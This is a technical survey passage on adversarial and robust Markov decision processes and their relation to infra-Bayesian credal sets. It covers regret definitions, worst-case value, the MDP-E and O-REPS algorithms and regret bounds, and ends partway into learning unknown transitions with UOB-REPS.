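# Adversarial and robust Markov decision processes, and their relation to infra-Bayesian credal sets

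## Markov decision processes, regret and worst-case value

Reinforcement learning studies programs that learn to act by trial and error. A learner observes a state, takes an action, incurs a loss or receives a reward, and moves to a new state. This is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the expected loss or reward. The classical version has no adversary. The learner may not know the probabilities, but they don't change, and it can learn them from enough data. Adversarial MDPs, robust MDPs and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that came out of AI alignment research, relax these assumptions in different ways.

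Sometimes only the losses are adversarial. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the example of a store manager who decides each period how many items to order. She can model the demand for her goods, but prices and storage costs depend on outside forces, so the model lets them change arbitrarily. *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback* (Neu, György and colleagues) makes a similar case for production and resource-allocation problems, where prices are usually the hardest part to model.

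Nilim and El Ghaoui note in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy is very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which practitioners often estimate poorly. The robust approach lets the probabilities lie anywhere in a set and plans for the worst case in that set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attaches such a set to each state-action pair and shows that the usual theory still holds if the sets are rectangular, which roughly means that the choice of probabilities at one pair does not restrict the choice at another. In its survey of earlier work, *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes models in which losses and transitions both change.

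Finally, the learner may be unable to write down a correct model. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that this is the normal condition of an agent in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other agents that predict it. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore work with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions with no weights on its members. An imagined opponent picks a distribution from the set. The robust literature calls this opponent nature, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* calls it Murphy. The opponent need not exist, since it is only a device for proving guarantees that hold for every distribution in the set.

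### The model

An episodic MDP has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the learner plays T episodes. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, use the common layered form. The states are divided into layers 0 to H − 1, and layer 0 holds only the starting state $s_0$. Every action in layer h leads to layer h + 1, and the episode ends after the last layer, so no state can recur within an episode. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) say in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* that the layers are not necessary but greatly simplify the notation. Any H-step MDP can be put in this form by making a separate copy of each state for each step, though S then counts the copies.

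The transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the loss function $\ell(s,a)$ takes values between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in state $s$. A policy may also depend on the whole history, but in an ordinary MDP with one fixed kernel and loss function, this does not improve on the best policy that uses only the current state.

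The value $V^\pi(s;\ell)$ is the expected loss from state $s$ to the end of the episode under policy $\pi$. One computes it backwards, starting from zero at the terminal state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a;\ell)=\ell(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s';\ell),\qquad V^\pi(s;\ell)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a;\ell).$$

$Q^\pi$ is the expected loss of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. To find the best policy, replace the average over actions by a minimum. The result is the Bellman equation:

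$$V^*(s)=\min_a\Big\{\ell(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big\}.$$

A driver leaves a depot by one of two roads (all numbers are illustrative). The highway has a loss of 0.1 for the toll and ends in a traffic jam with probability 0.2. The side road has a loss of 0.4 for time and never jams. The next layer has two states, clear and jammed, with losses of 0 and 1 whatever the driver does. The episode then ends, so H = 2. Working backwards, the clear state has value 0 and the jammed state has value 1. The highway therefore has expected loss 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the side road. The best policy takes the highway, and the value of the depot is 0.3.

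Much of the robust and infra-Bayesian literature does without episodes. The process runs forever, and a reward n steps ahead counts only $\gamma^n$ as much as a reward now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write this form with rewards, so the minimum becomes a maximum:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big\}.$$

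States can now recur and there is no last layer to start from, so $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation and must be solved for. With a single state that gives reward 0.5 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation is $V = 0.5 + 0.9V$, so $V = 5$. Some authors multiply the total by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of one step's reward.

### What the learner sees and what the adversary knows

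In an adversarial MDP, the transition kernel P stays fixed, but the loss function $\ell_t$ may change arbitrarily between episodes. Under full information, the learner sees all of $\ell_t$ after episode t, including the losses at states it never reached. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the H losses along its own path. In either case, the learner may or may not know P. Even-Dar and colleagues assume known transitions and full information, Neu and colleagues assume known transitions and bandit feedback, and Jin and colleagues address unknown transitions with bandit feedback.

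An oblivious adversary fixes all T loss functions before the first episode. It may know the learner's algorithm, but not the outcomes of the learner's random choices. An adaptive adversary picks each loss function after seeing what has happened so far. For the simpler problem of repeated choice without states, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) calls an adversary oblivious exactly when the loss of the current action does not depend on the learner's earlier actions. Li and Tsuchiya assume an oblivious adversary, whereas Jin and colleagues let $\ell_t$ depend on all random outcomes before episode t.

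### Hindsight regret

No learner can promise a low total loss against such an adversary, which is free to set every loss to 1. So the usual standard is relative. Hindsight regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy, chosen after all the losses are known. With $\pi_t$ for the learner's policy in episode t,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi_t}(s_0;\ell_t)-V^{\pi}(s_0;\ell_t)\Big].$$

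The policy with the smallest total loss makes this sum largest. Suppose the driver makes 100 trips, and the toll is 0.1 on 50 of them and 0.5 on the other 50. The highway's expected loss is then 0.3 on each low-toll trip and 0.7 on each high-toll trip, for a total of 50. The side road's total loss is 40, so it is the best single policy. A driver whose total loss was 46 has a regret of 6.

The aim in this literature is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T. Dividing the definition by T shows why:

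$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\pi_t}(s_0;\ell_t)=\min_\pi\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\pi}(s_0;\ell_t)+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}.$$

The left side is the learner's average loss, the first term on the right is the benchmark's average loss, and the last term is the gap between them. If regret were $2\sqrt T$, the gap would be 0.2 per episode after 100 episodes and 0.02 after 10,000. If regret were $0.1T$, the gap would stay at 0.1 regardless of the number of episodes. Regret can be negative because the learner may change its policy between episodes, while the benchmark must keep the same one.

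Limiting the benchmark to a single policy is a weakness. A driver who knew the tolls in advance would take the highway on cheap days and the side road on expensive ones, and would lose only 35. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) argues that it is unrealistic to expect any single policy to do well throughout when losses change adversarially. It instead uses dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a sequence of policies that may change every episode. The driver who lost 46 has a regret of 11 against the best such sequence.

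An adaptive adversary causes a subtler problem, because hindsight regret evaluates the benchmark policy on the losses that the learner's behaviour provoked, not those the benchmark would have provoked. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that sets every loss from the second round on to 1 if the learner's first action was a particular action y, and to 0 otherwise. A learner that opens with y incurs a loss of 1 on every later round, yet its regret is zero, because any other action on those rounds would have incurred the same loss. Had it opened with a different action, all those losses would have been 0. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which replays the whole game with the adversary reacting to the benchmark. The two notions agree for an oblivious adversary. MDP states do not cause this problem within an episode, since $V^\pi$ already follows the benchmark policy along its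 own path.

### Worst-case value

Robust and infra-Bayesian agents use a different yardstick, which is easier to state in rewards. Let $\mathcal E$ be the set of environments open to nature, and let $V^\pi_e(s_0)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. The worst-case value is

$$v^*=\max_\pi\,\min_{e\in\mathcal E}V^\pi_e(s_0),$$

the best expected reward that a policy can guarantee against every choice open to nature. It is also called the maximin value. In a robust MDP the members of $\mathcal E$ differ only in their transition kernels.

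If the driver's reward at each step is one minus the loss, a trip earns 2 minus its total loss. The toll is again 0.1, and the driver knows only that the highway jams with some probability between 0.1 and 0.6. The highway's worst-case expected reward is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. The side road earns 1.6 for certain, and choosing between the roads at random guarantees less, so $v^* = 1.6$ and the cautious driver takes the side road.

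Over many episodes the corresponding measure is worst-case-value regret, $T v^*-\sum_t V^{\pi_t}_{e_t}(s_0)$, where $e_t$ is the environment the learner actually meets in episode t. If it grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward in the long run is at least $v^*$, by the same division as before. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, set the two standards side by side for games in which an opponent's actions also affect the rewards and transitions. If $\pi^*$ is a policy that attains the worst-case value, then

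$$\max_\pi\sum_{t}V^\pi_{e_t}(s_0)\;\ge\;\sum_{t}V^{\pi^*}_{e_t}(s_0)\;\ge\;T\,v^*.$$

The best policy in hindsight does at least as well as $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ never earns less than its guarantee, so hindsight regret is never smaller than worst-case-value regret. Tian and colleagues call the worst-case standard the more modest goal.

Worst-case-value regret and hindsight regret can differ greatly when nature does not act adversarially. Suppose the highway jams with probability 0.1 on every trip, so that it earns 1.8 on average. A driver who always takes the side road has no worst-case-value regret, but their hindsight regret grows by 0.2 with every trip. This driver earns 1.6 per trip however rarely the highway jams. An agent is therefore not guaranteed to beat the worst-case value when no adversary is present, although the infra-Bayesian introduction presents that value as a lower bound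 that the agent will beat in that case.

### Averaging over a prior

Neither standard assigns probabilities to what the adversary might do, whereas a Bayesian puts a prior weight $w(e)$ on each environment, chooses the policy with the highest average $\sum_e w(e)V^\pi_e(s_0)$, and revises the weights as observations come in. Suppose the highway's jam probability is either 0.1 or 0.6, with weight w on 0.6. The highway's average loss is then 0.2 + 0.5w, so the Bayesian driver takes it whenever w is below 0.4. The worst-case driver takes the side road regardless of w.

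If the weights are sound, the Bayesian earns more on average. But her strongest guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of her hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the risk with a forecaster who believes that a sequence of coin flips comes from one coin with a fixed unknown bias. The flips actually come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However much data the forecaster has seen, at the end of each run he gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run.

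The same article describes a bet against Omega, an opponent who is good at predicting people. There are two yes-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega picks one to ask, and Bob, a Bayesian, may bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. Bob calculates that betting has an expected value of 0.05, so he accepts. But Omega picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right on both only a quarter of the time, so his true expected value is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.475. An agent who allows for every way Omega might pick the question refuses the bet, because only refusing guarantees zero. Bob would also have refused if his prior had put enough weight on an Omega who anticipates bets, but he would have had to think of that possibility beforehand.

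An agent can use different decision rules for different kinds of uncertainty. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, distinguish uncertainty for which one can reasonably choose a prior from Knightian uncertainty, where there are no grounds for choosing one. Their agent averages over the first kind and takes the minimum over the second. If only one environment is possible, the minimum is over a single value, so the rule reduces to ordinary expected value.

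The worst-case rule also requires judgment, because its choice depends on which environments go into the set. If nature can choose any jam probability from 0 to 1 on both roads, the worst-case loss is 1.4 on the side road and only 1.1 on the highway, so the cautious driver goes back to the highway.

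## Adversarial losses when the transitions are known

A learner that knows the transition kernel can calculate how often any policy will reach each state. All it lacks is knowledge of the future losses. Without states, this is the experts problem, in which the learner picks one of N options in each round and then sees the losses of all of them. A standard solution, exponential weights, keeps a probability $w_t(i)$ for each option and updates it after every round:

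$$w_{t+1}(i)=\frac{w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}}{\sum_j w_t(j)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(j)}}.$$

Options with high losses become less likely, and the step size $\eta$ sets how quickly. If the losses lie between 0 and M, a suitable $\eta$ keeps the regret to order $M\sqrt{T\log N}$.

One could apply this to an MDP by treating every deterministic policy as an option. There are $A^S$ such policies and an episode's loss is at most $H$, so the regret would be of order $H\sqrt{TS\log A}$. But the computation is impractical, since 20 states and 3 actions already give about 3.5 billion policies. Even-Dar and colleagues replaced this single experts problem with a small one at each state.

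### An experts algorithm at every state

Their method, MDP-E, runs a separate experts algorithm at each state, with the A actions as its options. Together, the action probabilities at all the states make up the policy $\pi_t$. Once the learner has seen $\ell_t$, it computes the action values $Q^{\pi_t}(s,a;\ell_t)$ and gives them to the experts algorithm at s as the losses of its actions. The immediate losses would not be enough, because a cheap action can lead to expensive states. With exponential weights at every state, the update is

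$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a;\ell_t)}.$$

Low regret at each state implies low regret overall because of the performance-difference identity. Write $q^\pi(s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ visits state s in an episode. Then

$$V^{\pi_t}(s_0;\ell_t)-V^{\pi}(s_0;\ell_t)=\sum_s q^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big[\pi_t(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a;\ell_t).$$

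To prove it, split the difference at a single state into two parts:

$$V^{\pi_t}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a\big[\pi_t(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[V^{\pi_t}(s')-V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

The first part is the extra loss from choosing one action by $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi$, when $\pi_t$ chooses all later actions either way. The second part is the original difference at the next layer, averaged over the states that $\pi$ reaches. Repeating the split until the episode ends leaves only terms of the first kind, each weighted by the probability that $\pi$ reaches its state.

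The following example illustrates the identity with made-up numbers. The first of two actions at $s_0$ leads to state x with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. Otherwise the learner goes to state y. At x, one action has loss 1 and the other has loss 0. All other losses are 0. A policy takes the first action at $s_0$ with probability p and the loss-1 action at x with probability r.

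Let $\pi_t$ have p = r = 0.5 and let $\pi$ have p = r = 0. Their expected losses are 0.25 and 0. Under $\pi_t$ the first action at $s_0$ has value 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the second has value 0.1, so choosing between them by $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi$ adds 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. At x, choosing by $\pi_t$ adds 0.5, but $\pi$ visits x with probability only 0.2, so this contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two contributions sum to 0.25, the difference between the expected losses.

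The weights $q^\pi(s)$ depend only on the benchmark policy, which is the same in every episode, so hindsight regret is a weighted sum of the regrets of the experts algorithms. Action values lie between 0 and H, so each of those regrets is of order $H\sqrt{T\log A}$. The weights sum to H because an episode visits one state per layer. The total is therefore of order $H^2\sqrt{T\log A}$, with no dependence on the number of states. *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) gives the same rate for MDP-E in the episodic setting.

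### Mixing time

Even-Dar and colleagues proved their bound for a single long run without episodes. The losses may change at every step, and T counts steps. They use rewards, but setting each loss to one minus the reward leaves the regret unchanged. Without restarts, the learner's current state depends on the policies it followed earlier, so a change of policy takes time to have its full effect.

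Mixing time measures how long. Let $dP^\pi$ be the distribution over states one step after distribution d, under policy $\pi$. The mixing time is a number $\tau$ such that, for every policy and every pair of distributions,

$$\lVert dP^\pi-d'P^\pi\rVert_1\;\le\;e^{-1/\tau}\,\lVert d-d'\rVert_1 .$$

If $\tau$ is 10, any difference in starting point shrinks by about a tenth at each step, and less than 1% of it is left after 50 steps.

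In the analysis, $\tau$ replaces the H used for episodes. An action value is now the total amount by which later losses exceed the policy's long-run average. This excess dies out, so the action value is at most $3\tau$. If the learner incurred each policy's long-run average loss immediately, its regret would be at most $3\tau\sqrt{T\log A}$. This bound comes from an earlier conference paper, *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour). The 2009 version gives $\sqrt{3\tau T\log A}$, but regret grows in proportion to the range of the losses, so the factor $3\tau$ should be outside the square root, as in the earlier paper.

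The delay after each change of policy adds further regret. The experts algorithms must change slowly, by at most $\sqrt{\log A/t}$ at step t, so that the learner's actual distribution over states stays within about $2\tau^2\sqrt{\log A/t}$ of the long-run distribution of its current policy. Over T steps this adds up to $4\tau^2\sqrt{T\log A}$, so the total regret is of order $\tau^2\sqrt{T\log A}$.

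This bound requires a single $\tau$ to hold for every policy, which is a strong assumption. The 2009 paper uses paging as one of its motivating examples, where a computer decides which pages to hold in a small memory. In its model, a policy that never swaps a page stays in its starting state forever, so no finite mixing time $\tau$ holds for every policy. For cases where $\tau$ is unreasonably large, the paper suggests competing only with policies that mix within a chosen time. Episodes avoid the problem because each one starts again from $s_0$.

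### Occupancy measures

MDP-E improves the policy one state at a time. Optimizing the whole policy at once is harder because the expected loss is not convex in the policy's parameters, and the usual tools of online optimization need convexity. Convexity means that the average of two choices never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. In the example, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.6p)r, which multiplies the parameters p and r together. The policy with p = 1 and r = 0 has loss 0, and the policy with p = 0 and r = 1 has loss 0.2. The policy halfway between them, with p = r = 0.5, has loss 0.25, which is worse than both.

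A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ visits the pair (s,a) in an episode. The awkward product (0.2 + 0.6p)r is then just one coordinate, $q^\pi(x,\text{costly})$. For any loss function,

$$V^\pi(s_0;\ell)=\sum_{s,a}q^\pi(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)=\langle q^\pi,\ell\rangle,$$

which is linear in $q^\pi$.

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries must be nonnegative, the entries at $s_0$ must sum to 1, and every later state must satisfy

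$$\sum_a q(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

These are the flow constraints. The left side is the probability of leaving $s'$ by some action, and the right side is the probability of arriving there. If P is known, the constraints are linear, so the tables that satisfy them form a convex polytope $\Delta$. The entries in each layer sum to 1, and the whole table sums to H.

Any table in $\Delta$ comes from a policy, which one recovers by dividing:

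$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{q(s,a)}{\sum_b q(s,b)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches s and may do anything there.

We can instead average the occupancy measures of the two policies above, rather than their parameters. The first policy visits x with probability 0.8 and always takes the free action there, while the second visits x with probability 0.2 and always takes the costly one. The average therefore puts 0.4 on (x, free) and 0.1 on (x, costly), and both actions at $s_0$ are equally likely. Dividing gives p = 0.5 and r = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The loss is 0.1, halfway between the two policies' losses of 0 and 0.2.

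The learner's task is now to choose a point $q_t$ in $\Delta$ before each episode and incur the loss $\langle q_t,\ell_t\rangle$. Hindsight regret becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_{q\in\Delta}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle q_t-q,\ell_t\rangle .$$

This is online linear optimization, a problem with well-developed methods.

### O-REPS

Zimin and Neu, in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, applied one of those methods, mirror descent. After each episode their algorithm, O-REPS, solves

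$$q_{t+1}=\arg\min_{q\in\Delta}\big\{\eta\langle q,\ell_t\rangle+D(q\,\|\,q_t)\big\},$$

$$D(q\,\|\,q')=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\log\frac{q(s,a)}{q'(s,a)}-\sum_{s,a}\big(q(s,a)-q'(s,a)\big).$$

The first term favors pairs that had low losses in the last episode. The second, the relative entropy D, is zero when q equals $q_t$ and grows as q moves away from $q_t$, so the new policy keeps most of what the learner gained from earlier episodes. The idea comes from Relative Entropy Policy Search, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning that puts a hard limit on D instead of adding it to the objective.

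The update splits into two steps. First ignore the flow constraints and multiply each entry by a factor that depends on its loss. Then project the result back onto $\Delta$:

$$\tilde q_{t+1}(s,a)=q_t(s,a)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(s,a)},\qquad q_{t+1}=\arg\min_{q\in\Delta}D(q\,\|\,\tilde q_{t+1}).$$

With one state and H = 1, the only constraint is that the occupancy's entries sum to 1. Zimin (2013), in *Online Learning in Markovian Decision Processes*, shows that the projection then divides each entry by the sum, so O-REPS reduces to exponential weights. For example, with occupancy (0.5, 0.5), losses (1, 0) and step size 0.5, the first entry becomes $0.5e^{-0.5}\approx 0.303$ and the second stays at 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 0.803, gives about (0.378, 0.622).

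With more states, dividing is not enough. In the two-layer example at p = r = 0.5, again with step size 0.5, the multiplication changes only the entry for the costly action, from 0.25 to about 0.152. The entries at x now sum to 0.402, but the actions at $s_0$ still lead there with probability 0.5. The projection makes these totals equal again and gives p ≈ 0.476 and r ≈ 0.378, so the new policy visits x less often and takes the costly action less often.

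To carry out the projection, Zimin and Neu give each state a multiplier v(s) for its flow constraint. They find the multipliers by minimizing a convex function without constraints. In terms of the policy, the result is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\mid s)\exp\Big(-\eta\,\ell_t(s,a)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big).$$

The multiplier $v(s')$ acts as a loss for reaching $s'$. MDP-E with exponential weights uses the same formula but replaces $v(s')$ with $\eta V^{\pi_t}(s';\ell_t)$, which comes from the Bellman equation. In the two-layer example, MDP-E gives the same r but a slightly lower p, about 0.463.

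Under bandit feedback the learner sees only the losses on its path, so it replaces $\ell_t$ in the update with an importance-weighted estimate:

$$\hat\ell_t(s,a)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(s,a)/q_t(s,a)&\text{if the learner visited }(s,a)\text{ in episode }t,\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a pair has loss 0.6 and the learner visits it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The estimate is right on average for every pair the learner has some chance of visiting. But it needs the exact value of $q_t(s,a)$, which the learner can calculate only if it knows P. Otherwise the learner has to work with a confidence set of kernels, as Zhang (2026) describes in *B²OMD*.

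### The regret of O-REPS

The analysis starts from a standard inequality for mirror descent. For every q in $\Delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle q_t-q,\hat\ell_t\rangle\;\le\;\frac{D(q\,\|\,q_1)}{\eta}+\sum_{t=1}^T\langle q_t-\tilde q_{t+1},\hat\ell_t\rangle .$$

The first term on the right is the penalty, which depends on how far the benchmark is from the starting point. The second is the stability term, which depends on how large the updates are. A larger step size reduces the penalty and increases the stability term.

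Suppose $q_1$ is the point of $\Delta$ with the greatest entropy. Then $D(q\,\|\,q_1)$ is at most the entropy of $q_1$. Layer $h$ has $S_h$ states and therefore $S_hA$ state-action pairs, so the entropy of $q_1$ on that layer is at most $\log(S_hA)$. Summing over the layers shows that $D(q\,\|\,q_1)$ is at most $H\log(SA/H)$, so the penalty is at most $H\log(SA/H)/\eta$.

Zimin and Neu start from the uniform policy instead, and this step of their proof can then fail. Suppose that in every layer only one of the A actions keeps the learner on a good path, and the benchmark always takes it. The uniform policy is still on the path in layer h with probability only $A^{-h}$, so $D(q\,\|\,q_1)$ equals $\tfrac12H(H+1)\log A$, which grows quadratically in H. An easy fix is to start at the point of greatest entropy, as Zimin does in his thesis for the full-information version. The same start makes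 the bandit proof work.

For the stability term, the inequality $e^{-x}\ge 1-x$ gives $q_t-\tilde q_{t+1}\le\eta\,q_t\hat\ell_t$ at every pair. The term is therefore at most

$$\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{s,a}q_t(s,a)\,\hat\ell_t(s,a)^2 .$$

Under full information $\hat\ell_t$ is the true loss, which is at most 1, and the entries of $q_t$ sum to H. The stability term is then at most $\eta HT$. Under bandit feedback $q_t\hat\ell_t$ is at most 1 at every pair, so each summand is at most $\hat\ell_t(s,a)$, whose expected value is at most 1. With SA pairs, the expected stability term is at most $\eta SAT$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two terms gives

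$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le 2H\sqrt{T\log\tfrac{SA}{H}}\quad\text{(full information)},\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_T\le 2\sqrt{HSAT\log\tfrac{SA}{H}}\quad\text{(bandit feedback)},$$

where the regret is an expected value. Leaving out logarithms, these are $H\sqrt T$ and $\sqrt{HSAT}$.

For example, take H = 10, S = 100, A = 5 and a million episodes, where an episode's loss can be as high as 10. The bounds are about 0.04 per episode under full information and 0.28 under bandit feedback. The bandit bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SA/H}$, about 7 here.

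Earlier bandit results were weaker or needed stronger assumptions. Neu and colleagues proved regret of order $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$ for a single long run, assuming that policies mix uniformly fast. An earlier bound for episodes required every policy to visit every state with at least some fixed probability, which O-REPS does not require. That condition rules out most deterministic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network.

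The O-REPS regret bound for bandit feedback is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Zimin and Neu describe an MDP made of S/H separate chains, each a sequence of H bandit problems with A actions, on which every algorithm has regret of at least $0.04\sqrt{HSAT}$. To see roughly why, suppose the learner is placed in a chain uniformly at random, so that it visits each state about TH/S times. A bandit problem with A actions and n rounds forces regret of order $\sqrt{An}$, so each state contributes about $\sqrt{ATH/S}$. Summing over the S states gives $\sqrt{HSAT}$.

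Under full information the matching is more delicate. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

$$\sqrt{H^2T\,\min\{H\log A,\ \log(SA/H)\}} .$$

O-REPS attains it unless S is larger than about $HA^{H-1}$, which is exponential in the episode length. When S is that large, the matching bound is of order $\sqrt{H^3T\log A}$, which Schlisselberg and colleagues prove for a different algorithm.

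Occupancy measures also help in a single long run, where $q(s,a)$ is the long-run fraction of time that the process spends at each state-action pair. Zimin's thesis proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{\tau T\log(SA)}$ for O-REPS in this setting. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) obtains nearly the same rate with a related method that optimizes over all past rewards at once and uses an entropy term to keep its choice from changing much between steps. Both bounds improve on MDP-E's by a factor of about $\tau^{3/2}$ but, unlike MDP-E's, depend on the logarithm of the number of states.

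### Local updates and the horizon

O-REPS must solve an optimization problem over the whole polytope after every episode. Local updates like those of MDP-E, known as policy optimization, need only one backward pass through the layers and a formula at each state. They are also a form of mirror descent, with a separate relative entropy for the action probabilities at each state. But their regret bounds have long been worse by a factor of H.

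Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, trace this factor to double counting. A loss in the last layer is part of the action values in every earlier layer, so a proof that bounds the stability of each state's update separately counts the same loss repeatedly. Two recent algorithms reduce the factor. The table omits logarithms, and a dash means the work gives no bound for that case.

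| Algorithm | Updates | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP-E, in episodes (Even-Dar and colleagues) | Local | $H^2\sqrt T$ | – |
| O-REPS (Zimin and Neu) | Whole polytope | $H\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Li and Tsuchiya | Local | – | $\sqrt{HS(H+A)T}$ |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Local | $\sqrt{H^3T}$ | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ |

Schlisselberg and colleagues measure stability by the variance of the action values instead of their squares. An action value can be as large as $H$, so the squares can add up to $H^3$ over an episode. The variances along the learner's path add up to at most the variance of the episode's total loss, which is no more than $H^2$. This bound doesn't apply directly, because the performance-difference identity weights states by the benchmark's visits and not the learner's. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the action values,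 chosen so that the terms weighted by the benchmark's visits cancel and only those weighted by the learner's visits remain.

Li and Tsuchiya change the value function itself. In place of the average action value at a state, they use

$$\tilde V(s)=-\frac1\eta\log\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\,\tilde Q(s,a)},$$

where $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the loss at (s,a) plus the expected $\tilde V$ of the next state. This value is never higher than the average, so it makes the estimates more optimistic, and the optimism carries back from layer to layer. The resulting local updates together solve a single problem over occupancy measures. It differs from that of O-REPS in its entropy term, which charges for changes in the action probabilities at each state but not directly for changes in how often the policy visits it. In the two-layer example their update gives p ≈ 0.467, between the values for MDP-E and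 O-REPS. Because the updates solve one joint problem, the proof can bound their stability together. Their bandit bound is within a constant factor of the optimal rate, apart from logarithms, whenever there are at least as many actions as steps.

Under full information, the best local bound is still a factor of $\sqrt H$ larger than $H\sqrt T$. Schlisselberg and colleagues give an example that suggests why. In the first half of each episode the learner faces $H/2$ unrelated experts problems with small losses, and in the second half a single experts problem with losses of order $H$. The first half contributes regret of order $H/\eta$ and the second contributes $\eta H^2T$, so changing the step size $\eta$ to reduce one increases the other. No single $\eta$ brings the sum below order $\sqrt{H^3T}$, so closing the gap with local updates probably requires different step sizes at different states.

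## Adversarial losses when the transitions must be learned

O-REPS needs the transition kernel P for its flow constraints and, under bandit feedback, for its loss estimates. P never changes, so a learner that doesn't know it can estimate it from its own trajectories. But a small estimation error in every episode can add up to more regret than the changing losses cause.

Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, handled the full-information case by running mirror descent over all kernels still plausible given the data. This gives regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$. Jin and colleagues reached the same rate under bandit feedback with the algorithm UOB-REPS, short for upper occupancy bound relative entropy policy search.

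### UOB-REPS step by step

The learner counts its visits $N(s,a)$ to each pair and the number $M(s'\mid s,a)$ of those visits that led to $s'$. The empirical kernel is the ratio of the two:

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{M(s'\mid s,a)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}.$$

To save computation, the learner updates this estimate only when the count of some pair has doubled. The period between two updates is an epoch.

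The confidence set $\mathcal P$ of an epoch contains every kernel $\hat P$ that satisfies, for each triple $(s,a,s')$,

$$\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\iota}{n}}+\frac{14\,\iota}{3n},\qquad n=\max\{1,N(s,a)-1\},\quad \iota=\ln\frac{TSA}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-4\delta$, the true kernel lies in the set in every epoch. The set shrinks as the counts grow. With S = 100, A = 4, a million episodes and $\delta=0.01$, $\iota$ is about 24.4. If a transition occurred on 20% of 10,000 visits to a state-action pair, the set then allows probabilities from about 0.144 to 0.256. At the same frequency over a million visits, the range narrows to about 0.195 to 0.205.

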